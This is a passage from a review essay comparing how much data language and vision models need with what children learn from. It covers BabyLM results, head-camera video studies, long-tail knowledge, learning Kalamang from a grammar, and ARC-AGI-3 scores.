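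*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) kept this cap for the 2026 round. The rules also let teams use text or feedback from an approved larger model. Words the larger model writes count towards the cap, but the words it was trained on count only if the team copies its output probabilities. An entry can therefore stay within the cap while benefiting indirectly from far more text.

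The tests have changed from year to year. The table lists five that compare probabilities, with the score expected from guessing.

| Test | What the model has to do | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the acceptable sentence in a pair | 50% |
| EWoK | Prefer the continuation that fits a described situation | 50% |
| COMPS | Infer that a new kind of thing shares its category's properties | 50% |
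| Entity tracking | Pick the contents of a box after items have moved | 20% |
| GlobalPIQA | Pick a sensible way to do an everyday physical task | 37.5% |

Teams also fine-tune their models on language-understanding tasks. Since 2025, the organisers have compared the models with people too, for example by checking whether people take longer to read words to which a model assigns a low probability.

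The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, changed the network so that each layer receives its own combination of the outputs of all earlier layers. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, trained one network on both masked prediction and next-token prediction. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that GPT-BERT scored 81% on BLiMP with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. Individual people agree with the expected answers nearly 90% of the time, and their pooled judgments agree 96% of the time. But most of GPT-BERT's training text was unlike what a child hears. Bazin and colleagues estimate that only about 19% of it was transcribed speech and 10% was speech to children.

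GPT-BERT was still hard to beat a year later. The table gives average language-test scores from *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). The organisers trained the baselines themselves, and the best baselines in the first two rows are versions of GPT-BERT.

| 2025 track | Leading entry | Its score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 |
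| Strict-Small | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Interaction | BLM | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Text and images | BitMar | 49.0 | 55.8 |

The leading entries mostly changed what the model had to predict. AMLM-Hard-Decay more often hides tokens that the model predicts poorly, so that less training goes to easy guesses. In the Interaction track, where models could learn from a larger one, BLM wrote story endings and was trained with a Llama model's grades as rewards. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between computing power and scores in the two text-only tracks in 2025. In one experiment, splitting words into meaningful parts instead of statistically common fragments improved scores by about 20% on EWoK and 40% on entity tracking.

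### Curricula and pictures

Many teams tried a curriculum, presenting simple text before complex text, roughly as a child might meet it. They ranked texts by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity, but no ranking improved results consistently. Choosing examples by their effect on the model worked better. One team grouped examples by how strongly they influenced the model's predictions, and another chose the text the model was most uncertain about. The first team's gains didn't depend on going from easy to hard, so they give little support to the idea that children learn efficiently because their input gets harder over time.

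Adding captioned pictures did not help either. No entry beat the organisers' image-and-text baselines in 2024, and the only new entry in 2025 scored well below them. These results are weak evidence against learning from sight, because teams had to use precomputed image representations, which the organisers now suspect limited the models. Captioned still pictures are also very different from the video recorded by a camera on a child's head.

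In 2026 the organisers dropped the image and interaction tracks, partly because few teams had entered them, and allowed both approaches in the main tracks. They added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million words in total. They scheduled the workshop for late October in Budapest, at the language-processing conference EMNLP.

On 8 September 2026, the top model on the Strict-Small leaderboard came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that designs and runs its own experiments. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that the model scored 42.25 overall, against 41.80 for the best model from another team. The leaderboard is separate from the workshop's awards. Part of the method was to hide more of the nearby clues to a missing word, so the model had to use information from earlier in the passage.

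The overall score averages seven language tests with two measures of resemblance to people, on which low scores are normal, so it is not a percentage of correct answers. The ten models that Yang and colleagues compare scored from 67% to 73% on BLiMP, from 17% to 29% on entity tracking and from 36% to 41% on GlobalPIQA. Even the leading models, then, are close to guessing when they have to follow objects from place to place or judge how everyday things work. Their BLiMP scores are lower than the 81% that GPT-BERT reached with the same number of words in 2024. The cap on rereading may be one reason, but the texts and the scoring have changed too.

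### How far the grammar goes

Linguists care about these results because of an argument Noam Chomsky made in the 1960s. The sentences children hear are consistent with countless grammars, yet children settle on the right one. Chomsky concluded that they must be born with constraints that rule out most of the others. Language models have no such built-in constraints, and some researchers now say that the models' success refutes the argument.

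Bazin and colleagues reviewed the BabyLM winners and related studies, and found that no model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently reached human level on any syntax benchmark. The models did worst on the rare constructions at the centre of Chomsky's argument. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, for example, a speaker has to move "can", the auxiliary verb of the main clause. Moving the first auxiliary verb, "is", would wrongly give "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Models trained on 9.6 million words of conversations with children failed to follow the correct rule. On a benchmark built around such constructions, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% overall but hardly better than chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help.

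A model can also represent grammar without relying on it. Researchers test this by giving a model examples that fit two rules, one about grammar, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and one about the surface of the sentence, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and then checking which rule it applies to new sentences. Most of the 2023 BabyLM entries followed the surface rule, and the winner of the 100-million-word track favoured the grammatical rule only slightly. RoBERTa models learned grammatical features from a few million words but needed billions before they tended to use those features to generalise.

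Using text closer to what children hear made surprisingly little difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues argue that a good model of a child should benefit from a child's input, so children and language models probably learn in different ways. I find this suggestive at most. BLiMP tests common grammar that almost any English text illustrates, and speech to children may be useful because of the situation it occurs in, which a transcript leaves out.

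Bazin and colleagues don't claim to have shown that innate grammar is necessary, since a better general-purpose learner might succeed where current models fail. They compare the models with adults because, they argue, children process syntax like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. If anything, the comparison favours the models, which are usually trained on the same text several times.

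On common grammar, though, models trained on little text have mostly caught up with those trained on far more. Charpentier and colleagues found that some models in the Strict and Interaction tracks did about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The larger model's extra training text helped it much more in language understanding, where the small models were still well behind. In one study, models trained on 100 million words were also worse than children at telling whether a speaker follows the usual rules of cooperative conversation, especially the rule of giving as much information as the listener needs.

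### Models trained on one family's speech

The BabyLM texts mix many sources, whereas a real child learns mostly from one household. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained separate models on the speech from each of 20 English-speaking families. They used transcripts from BabyView, a collection of head-camera recordings of children aged six months to three years. The largest single-family dataset had about 725,000 tokens, and all 20 together had 2.8 million.

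On Zorro, a grammar test like BLiMP with a simpler vocabulary, GPT-2 models averaged 55% when trained on speech from one family and reached 67% when trained on speech from all of them. Scores on EWoK, which tests world knowledge, stayed at chance (50%) however much of this speech the models were trained on. On COMPS, even the best model reached only 51%. Feng and colleagues suggest that talk at home may not contain enough about the wider world. Scores on EWoK and COMPS improved when they trained models on up to 200 million words of child-style dialogue written by GPT-4. Real transcripts of that size don't exist, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the amount of text or its content made the difference.

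They also asked whether these models could predict the age at which children learn particular words. The probability a model gave to a word was somewhat related to that age, but it predicted the age no better than a count of how often the word occurred.

In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) compared households more fairly by taking 100,000 words from each of 16 children. They trained 144 models and tested each on new speech from every household. All 16 children's models predicted their own household better than the others, by 0.77 bits per word on average. About 95% of that advantage came from the roughly 6% of tested words that were not in the model's training data. These may include names, words for rare objects and transcription errors. A model that only counts sequences of up to five words showed much the same pattern of similarity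 between households.

So the main difference between homes was vocabulary. Grammar scores varied little between households, at least compared with how much they varied between training runs. Mixing speech from up to 18 children, while keeping the total at 100,000 words, clearly improved the prediction of new speech from the same group but did not clearly improve grammar.

At this scale, GPT-2 needed between 800,000 and 1.6 million words before it predicted the BabyView speech better than the five-word counts did. Better training settings lowered this to between 400,000 and 800,000. The best settings usually included stronger regularisation, a way of discouraging memorisation, so some of the apparent need for data came from the training method. The whole BabyView collection has 4.67 million words, far fewer than a child hears in the first few years, so although these experiments can show how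 household speech varies, they can't show what a model could learn from everything one child hears.

### Children speed up, and models don't

All of these tests compare learners after a fixed amount of language. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) compares how quickly they improve as they get more of it. The data on children come from checklists on which parents marked the words their child said. The checklists cover 1,841 children aged eight months to three years, with at least three per child from different ages.

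Frank's model gives the probability $P$ that a child says a particular word at age $t$, in months. Leaving out a constant, it is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \xi + \kappa\,\log\frac{t}{18} - \delta$$

where $\xi$ is the child's general efficiency at learning words, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the word, and the exponent $\kappa$ determines how fast the odds grow with age. If $\kappa$ is 1, a child who is twice as old has twice the odds of saying the word. Children hear speech at a fairly steady rate, so this would mean that every hour of it counts the same. If $\kappa$ is greater than 1, later hours count for more.

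Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying a certain word at 18 months. With an exponent of 1, the chance at 24 months is 13%. With an exponent of 11.5, Frank's estimate for one of the American groups, it is 75%, because the odds grow by a factor of $(24/18)^{11.5} \approx 27$. The estimates for the five groups ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and in the fitted model 99.5% of children have an exponent above 1. An exponent of 1 fits the data badly, since it would spread the ages at which children learn the words on the list from five months to 21 years.

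For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of conversations with children, about as many words as a three-year-old has heard. For each of 609 words, Frank fitted an S-shaped curve to the fall in the model's prediction error as training data grew. The curve's steepness, which is in the same units as $\kappa$, was typically about 1. It was similar within a single training run and across separate models trained on 18 different amounts of text, from half a million words upwards. Other architectures trained on books and Wikipedia gave similar values.

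The models' average error followed a scaling law in which the part that more data can remove shrinks in proportion to $D^{-0.32}$, where $D$ is the amount of training data. Each doubling of the data therefore removed about 20% of that part, whether from one million words to two or from 12 million to 24. For children, the share removed by each doubling rose with age.

The comparison could be unfair because Frank measured children across ages and models across words, and used different formulas for each. To check this, Frank applied the language-model method to the children. The table gives both sets of estimates.

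| Learners | Number | Main estimate | Language-model method |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English, group 1 | 639 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| American English, group 2 | 152 | 12.9 | 8.2 |
| American English, group 3 | 162 | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Norwegian | 792 | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Japanese | 96 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-2 | | | 1.2 |

The children's numbers fall, partly because averaging over children who learn a word at different ages makes the curve less steep. Correcting for this brings them back to between 10.4 and 13.8. Even without the correction, the children's numbers are at least five times the models' value, so the estimation method can't explain the difference.

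Frank counts from birth, but newborns may learn little from the words around them. If a child learned nothing about words in the first nine months, counting from nine months would halve the exponent at 18 months, though it would still be between 5 and 7.

The parents' reports are a more serious concern. Frank used the words that children say because parents report these more reliably than the words that children understand. But toddlers who get better at speaking may suddenly say dozens of words they have understood for months, and the checklist would record this as rapid learning. A language model doesn't have to learn to pronounce words, so nothing comparable would affect its curve. Frank acknowledges that the reports mix vocabulary with general speaking ability, and calls for direct measures of vocabulary. Until researchers have those, I would be more confident that there is a difference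 than about how large it is.

Children's brains also mature. Their memory improves and they recognise words faster, so they get more out of each sentence. Researchers can't separate the effects of age and experience, because the two increase together and nobody can give one-year-olds three years' worth of speech. If maturation explains most of the acceleration, the finding is more about how the learner changes than about how people learn from data. The acceleration is unlikely to come from parents talking more, because recordings showed no significant change in words per hour as children got older.

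Frank's other explanation is that children learn to learn. A child who knows the words for most things in the room can guess that an unfamiliar word refers to the unfamiliar object, and grammar gives clues to what a new verb means. Pre-training should help a language model in the same way.

The closest equivalent in language models is in-context learning, which does not appear reliably with so little text. Charpentier and colleagues considered replacing fine-tuning with prompts in the 2025 challenge, but decided against it because the models were too poor at in-context learning. They cite evidence that the network components behind this ability form only after a model has been trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. By Frank's estimate of 561,000 words a month, a three-year-old has heard about 20 million words, roughly a hundredth as many.

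## What models learn from a child's visual experience

Psychologists have recorded what children see as well as hear at home by asking parents to fit small cameras to their children's heads. *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes over 500 hours of video from three children, who wore a camera for about two hours a week, starting at six to eight months old and ending at two or two and a half years. *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) describes video from a sharper camera with a field of view tall enough to capture both an adult's face and the toy in the child's hands. This collection, which also supplied the household transcripts above, has grown to 868 hours from 31 families.

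These videos cover only a small part of each child's experience. Sam, the SAYCam child with the most video, was filmed for roughly 200 hours, a little over 2% of his waking time during the two years he was recorded. The BabyView recordings average 28 hours per family. A model trained on these videos gets far less visual input than a child does, so its failures are weaker evidence against the learning method than the failures of the BabyLM models. The camera also shows only approximately where the child is looking. According to eye-tracking studies cited in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), 80% of children's gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the picture.

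### A million years of video, or two

In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, Orhan (2021) estimated how much video a model would have to watch to recognise objects as well as people do. About half of the 1,301 hours of training video came from feature films, and the rest came from SAYCam and from head-camera recordings by adults. Orhan pre-trained networks on all of it and on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of it, then fine-tuned them on 13 labelled ImageNet photographs per category. In an earlier experiment, two trained people had studied the same number of examples. Their five best guesses included the right category about 88% and 95% of the time, so Orhan took 90% as human level.

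One group of networks used DINO, the student-and-teacher method described earlier. The other used temporal classification, which trains a network to identify the five-minute stretch of video that a frame came from. Trained on all the video, the DINO networks scored 43.7% and the temporal classification networks scored 42.6%. Orhan fitted a straight line to the scores against the logarithm of the hours of video and extended it to 90%. The table gives the years of video needed, counting 24 hours of video per day.

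| Labelled photographs | Temporal classification | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of ImageNet, as for the people | 900,000 | 1.4 billion |
| 2% of ImageNet | 6,400 | 2.3 million |
| All of ImageNet, network frozen | 3.9 | 1,000 |

The estimates depend heavily on the number of labels. Doubling the labelled share of ImageNet from 1% to 2% cuts the video needed by a factor of about 140 for temporal classification and 600 for DINO. Orhan acknowledges that this matters for the comparison, because the two people had learned the names of many of these objects before the experiment.

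They also depend heavily on the slope of the line. If a model scores $a$ per cent with the video available and gains $b$ percentage points each time the video increases tenfold, the line reaches 90% when the video has grown by a factor of

$$10^{(90-a)/b}$$

Orhan's estimates imply that $b$ is about 7 for temporal classification and 4.6 for DINO, which gives factors of roughly 6 million and 10 billion. A difference of 2.4 points in the slope changes the factor more than a thousandfold. DINO's line is flatter mainly because DINO scored about nine points higher than temporal classification with only 1.3 hours of video. DINO also scored slightly higher with the most video, yet by this calculation it needs far more data. The measured scores span a thousandfold range of video, and DINO's line is extrapolated ten-billionfold beyond that.

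Orhan had also kept the networks and images small. Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, varied network size and image resolution along with the amount of video, which now reached about 5,000 hours, mostly from adults' head cameras. The method was a masked autoencoder, which hides 80% of an image and learns to fill it in. Orhan fitted the scores of 78 models with

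$$\text{accuracy} = (\alpha_D \log D + \beta_D)(\alpha_N \log N + \beta_N)(\alpha_R \log R + \beta_R)$$

where $D$ is the amount of video, $N$ the number of parameters and $R$ the number of pixels per image. The best model had 633 million parameters and scored 59.8% with 1% of ImageNet's labels and 71.4% with 2%. Quadrupling all three quantities would raise these scores to 83.5% and 93.6%, according to the formula. That would take 20,000 hours of video, or 2.3 years without sleep, and Orhan concluded that human-level recognition is possible with human-like amounts of data.

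The two papers are compatible. When Orhan considered only the smallest network and the lowest resolution, the new data still implied between one million and 100 million years of video. The earlier estimate was therefore high largely because it relied on more video to make up for a small network.

Extrapolating fourfold is much safer than extrapolating ten-billionfold, but human-level performance is still a projection, and it requires the more generous number of labels. The formula also doesn't cap scores at 100%. With 2% of the labels, the projected score rises from 83.1% to 93.6% when all three quantities double for the second time. At that rate, a third doubling would take it to about 104%, so the real curve must flatten somewhere near the human level Orhan wants to predict. Orhan reports broadly consistent results with two other formulas. On distorted images, such as sketches and silhouettes,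 the best model scored 39.0% against 72.3% for people, and according to the formula it would need 14 years of video to come close.

Results from video recorded only by children are less encouraging. Long and colleagues trained DINOv2, a later version of DINO, on SAYCam and BabyView together, then trained a classifier on the frozen network with all of ImageNet's labels. Its top-1 accuracy was 53.3%, compared with 77.6% for a network pre-trained on ImageNet's own photographs. Increasing the BabyView video from 430 to 868 hours left the score unchanged. They estimated that matching people would take more than ten million hours of video, or over 1,100 years. But they too kept the network the same size while varying the amount of data, so their estimate has the same weakness as Orhan's first one.

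Training on Ego4D, 3,670 hours of video from adults' head cameras, gave almost the same score, 54.4%, so the child's point of view does not seem to be the main obstacle. Head-camera video of any kind shows the same rooms and objects for hours, often blurred, unlike ImageNet's curated photographs.

### Objects and words from one child's recordings

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child’s perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on Sam's recordings alone. The networks had no built-in knowledge of objects, people or space. They then froze the networks and tested them on nine tasks, including recognising objects and places and outlining objects in a picture. On average, the best network reached about 70% of the score of one pre-trained on all of ImageNet, while an untrained network reached 18.6%. Networks trained on the other two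 children's video reached 66.5% and 64.5%.

The representations grouped animals, vehicles and food without labels. However, they responded more to the background than the ImageNet network's did, probably because each object appeared in few settings. Orhan and Lake also trained a model to complete the lower half of a picture. The model usually got the colour and rough outline right, but was poor at details such as a dog's legs. Most of the nine tests used large labelled sets to train a final layer, so they don't show how few labels would be enough.

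In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could learn what words refer to. They trained it on 61 hours of Sam's video, about 1% of his waking time over the period, with 37,500 transcribed utterances. They used contrastive learning, treating an utterance and a frame from the same moment as the matching pair. For each test question, the model received a word such as "ball" and had to pick the matching picture from four.

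The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two tests. One used 22 words and frames from Sam's recordings, and the other used 64 words and photographs of single objects on a white background.

| Model | Sam's recordings | Objects on white |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 25 |
| Utterances paired with random frames | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| Untrained vision network | 38.0 | 23.4 |
| Trained on Sam's recordings | 61.6 | 34.7 |
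| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Classifier trained on labelled pictures | 81.6 | 90.7 |

Shuffling the pairs removed all of the model's advantage, which shows that it learned from words and sights occurring together. It came close to CLIP on Sam's recordings, but this is weak evidence about how much data such learning needs, because many of those frames are hard to label with one word, which lowers CLIP's score too. On clear photographs, CLIP made almost no mistakes, while the model trained on Sam's video was right about a third of the time. Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise meaningfully. The results in the second column support that only for a modest level of generalisation.

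The model wrongly linked "hand" to sand because Sam's parents mostly mentioned hands when he was playing with sand. A child can avoid this mistake by noticing what a speaker is looking at or pointing to. Vong and colleagues also estimated that one directly labelled picture is worth at least seven ordinary utterances. The model had some help that a child doesn't get, because it read transcripts with the words already separated and went through the data many times.

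In *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, Vong and Lake (2026) repeated the experiment with all three SAYCam children, using automatic transcripts. On 41 words, models trained and tested on the same child's recordings scored 51% for Sam, 49% for Asa and 43% for Alice. The success with Sam was therefore not a fluke, and it also held for videos the model had never seen. But training on 3.5 times as much of Sam's data raised the score on the original 22 words from 56.9% to only 63.2%.

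One reason may be that people seldom talk about what is in front of the camera. Vong and Lake used CLIP to judge how well each utterance matched its frame, and found a close match for only 7.6% of Sam's pairs and under 5% of the other children's. They suggest that the number of close matches determines how well a model learns. The evidence is thin, since Sam had nearly three times as many close matches as Asa, and the model trained on his data did only two points better.

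### Motion, depth and hidden objects

Babies learn how things move long before they can name them. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to learn this kind of knowledge from BabyView's 868 hours of video. The model receives two frames less than half a second apart, with 90% of the second hidden, and has to fill in the hidden part. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the model can use the few visible patches of the second to work out what has moved.

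Aw and colleagues then extract information from the trained model by changing its input slightly, which requires no labelled examples. To outline a cup, for example, they shift one small patch of the cup and see which other parts of the picture the model moves with it. To judge depth, they give the model two views taken side by side and measure how far each point shifts between them, since nearer things shift more.

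At tracking motion in real videos, the model was competitive with specialised systems trained on labels. It was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was further away, though a supervised system that also used two views did better. At outlining objects, it rivalled several supervised systems but not the best one. Training on 132 hours of video from a single child gave similar results on most tasks, even with a single pass through the video in roughly the order the child had experienced it.

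Performance depended heavily on what the model had to predict. It fell substantially when Aw and colleagues hid 45% of each frame, which left the same total amount visible. V-JEPA 2, a video model that predicts representations of hidden regions instead of their pixels, also did worse when trained on the same BabyView video. This comparison partly reflects how the models were tested, because ordinary self-supervised models offer no equally good way to extract answers without labels. Aw and colleagues also wrote the procedures for outlining objects and judging depth themselves. They suggest that evolution might have given children similar procedures, which are short enough that they could fit in a genome.

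The model scored close to 100% in almost every category of a simple physics test, in which a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects. The test is lenient, since a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting picture was. It also covers only brief moments, so it doesn't test object permanence, the knowledge that hidden objects still exist.

Models trained on a child's visual experience do badly on tests of intuitive physics. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reported that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, learned intuitive physics without built-in knowledge, and proposed trying video of what infants see. Su, LeGris and colleagues tried this with SAYCam in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025). They used IntPhys2, a newer test that pairs possible events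 with impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. A model passes if its predictions are further off for the impossible event.

The SAYCam model scored 50%, which is chance. V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%, while people score 96%. V-JEPA 2 was also among the models that scored close to 100% on Aw and colleagues' physics test, so a high score on that test is not evidence that a model understands hidden objects.

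### Where the gap lies in sight and in language

Long and colleagues found that language models improved steadily with more transcripts of speech to children, while their vision models hardly improved with more video. They suspect that the transcripts made the task easier because they had already separated the speech into words, whereas nothing had divided the video into objects. Part of the apparent advantage of language may therefore come from the models not having to pick out words from continuous speech, as children do.

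Language and vision models both learn most easily what recurs in almost every sample, such as common grammar or the way an object's parts move together. They need far more data to learn things that each appear rarely, such as people's birthplaces or many of ImageNet's categories. Long and colleagues point out that toddlers don't know all of those categories either. Some of the measured gap therefore comes from testing models on knowledge that young children lack.

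Infants under one year old show object permanence, but V-JEPA 2 does not, even after training on over a million hours of video. More video of the same kind seems unlikely to help much. Su and colleagues suggest that models may need to learn from their own movements, as children do when they reach for a toy or turn their heads. Researchers can test part of this idea with BabyView, which uses motion sensors to record the child's head movements alongside the video. Alternatively, a better training objective might be enough. Aw and colleagues' model learned much more from the same BabyView video because they changed what it had to predict, but it compares only two frames at a time and would need a longer memory to keep track of a hidden toy.

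## Whether pre-trained models learn something new from few examples

Models trained on one child's words or video have learned far less than an adult. The largest pre-trained models have learned a great deal, so it is fairer to compare how many examples they and adults need to learn another skill, provided that skill is new. A model that translates French after five demonstrations may have been trained on millions of French sentences in pre-training, in which case it learned very little from the demonstrations.

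### Rare facts and rare pictures

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how much a model's knowledge of a fact depends on the number of related pre-training documents. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of quiz questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000, an average gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase.

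Exposure to relevant documents affects what a model knows, and isn't just a sign that a question is easy. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by training a smaller model twice, once on a standard web collection and once on the same collection without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The removed documents made up about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that had few.

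Larger models knew more rare facts, but the improvement was slow. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for BLOOM and estimated that a model would need over $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Their introduction gives $10^{15}$ as an example, and even that is thousands of times larger than any model they tested. The human score is a poor measure of memory, because the people could read the relevant text as they answered. When given a paragraph containing the answer, the models no longer struggled with rare facts either.

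Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar trend for images. They tested ten versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and 24 models that generate pictures. For 4,029 concepts, they counted how often each appeared in both an image and its caption in the pre-training data. Performance followed

$$\text{score} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

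where $f$ is the number of matching image-caption pairs, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. If $b$ is 10 points, raising the score on a concept from 40% to 70% takes 1,000 times as many pairs. This is what the paper means by "exponential" data.

The trend remained when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and when models were trained only on computer-generated pictures and captions. The researchers also collected 130,000 photographs of 290 rare concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, although the gap was smaller for larger models.

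Unlike Kandpal and colleagues, they did not vary the frequency of a concept and retrain the model, so some of the trend could arise because rarer concepts are harder to recognise. For example, a tropical kingbird is harder to tell from other birds than a dog is from a car. The test also gave the models only the names of the concepts. A person who had never heard of a wormsnake would do badly too, but might recognise one after seeing a single picture.

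Later models still have these problems. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews later work and reports persistent failures on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge, even as larger models have improved on average. High scores without examples therefore often result from heavy exposure during pre-training. To test how well a model learns, researchers have to give it something unfamiliar and the means to learn it.

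### Translating a language from one book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesia, has almost no presence on the web, but a linguist has written a grammar of it that runs to about 500 pages. Tanzer and colleagues based a translation test on the language in 2023. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the model may use the grammar, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences, and must translate unseen sentences with no change to its weights.

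*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the main scores for translating from English, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with the correct one. Tanzer and colleagues' best model scored 45.8, and a linguist working from the same kind of material scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read the whole grammar at once, later scored 59.1.

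The model seems to have learned a language from a textbook about as well as a person can. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, raise two doubts. First, the comparison may be unreliable, because the original test sets contained only 50 short, easy sentences each and the linguist may have learned from the test sentences themselves. Second, the model may learn only from the translated examples in the grammar, not from its explanations. To test the second doubt, they separated the explanations from the examples and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model. The table gives their scores, which also account for word order and so are not comparable with those above.

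| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations from the grammar | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples from the grammar | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with word-by-word analysis | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole grammar | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole grammar, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

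The examples take up less than a fifth of the book but account for most of the improvement. Aycock and colleagues conclude that the model can't make effective use of grammatical explanations when it translates. That seems slightly too strong, because the explanations alone doubled the score for translation into Kalamang, and adding them to everything else raised it by three points. But some of this gain could come from Kalamang words that appear in the explanations, and three points is a small difference on a test of 100 sentences.

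Shaw and colleagues repeated the experiment with Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in Central Africa but little text online. They scanned a 373-page grammar that had never been digitised and asked native speakers to help judge the translations. Example sentences again helped most. The grammar alone was better than nothing but did not work well. The models conveyed meaning better than they produced natural, grammatical Kanuri.

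A pre-trained model can learn a useful amount of a new language from one or two thousand sentence pairs, because it builds on what it learned about translation and grammar in pre-training. The theory that in-context learning means choosing among patterns from pre-training can account for this reuse of earlier learning. It has more trouble explaining how the model learns Kalamang vocabulary, which has to come from the prompt.

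### Games without instructions

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure how efficiently a system deals with unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change and has to work out the rule. According to The Decoder, both versions were effectively saturated by March 2026, largely because developers had built software around the models to help them search for answers.

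Chollet (2026) introduced the third version, ARC-AGI-3, that month. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. The games avoid language and specialised knowledge, and rely only on basic notions that people acquire early, such as what an object is. People could solve all the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. The score depends on the number of moves as well as on success, so a system can't do well by trying everything.

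Scores rose quickly after that, as the table shows.

| Date in 2026 | System | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | below 1% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's software | 99.9% |
| December | Tufa Labs, contest winner | 72.56% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra, special adapter | 100% |

The September figures are from Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), and the December figures are from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). A harness is the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. Constantin's title suggests that the higher score is weak evidence of the model's ability. However, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game when the software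 kept the model's previous reasoning and condensed long histories. No leading model had got past the first level of that game with the standard software.

Human players also remember what they were thinking a few moves ago. If the September software mainly provides this kind of memory, the 99.9% is a fairer comparison with people than the 62.7%, unless the software also contains strategies for the games.

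The number of moves is the most relevant result for sample efficiency. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that once such a model understands how a game works, it generally needs about as many moves as people do. Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes a post in which ARC Prize says that Astra did better than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline was originally a demanding one, the second-best human result, but *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation revised the scoring because a lucky early choice could matter too much.

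In Dubey and colleagues' small game, an agent with no prior knowledge needed over 1,000 times as many actions as people. Astra's results on different games suggest that much of that gap came from missing knowledge rather than an inability to learn quickly, but they don't show how much practice it took to acquire that knowledge. The foundation had published 25 of the games, and developers could also train models on similar ones. By Chollet's own definition of intelligence, that experience counts against the model's efficiency. Marcus accepts that the results are impressive but expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, where answers are harder to check.

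Smaller systems have also improved quickly on the older puzzles. The winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest solved 91.25% of a private set, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Entries have to run offline, so neither winner relied on access to a leading company's model during the test.

### Teaching facts to the weights

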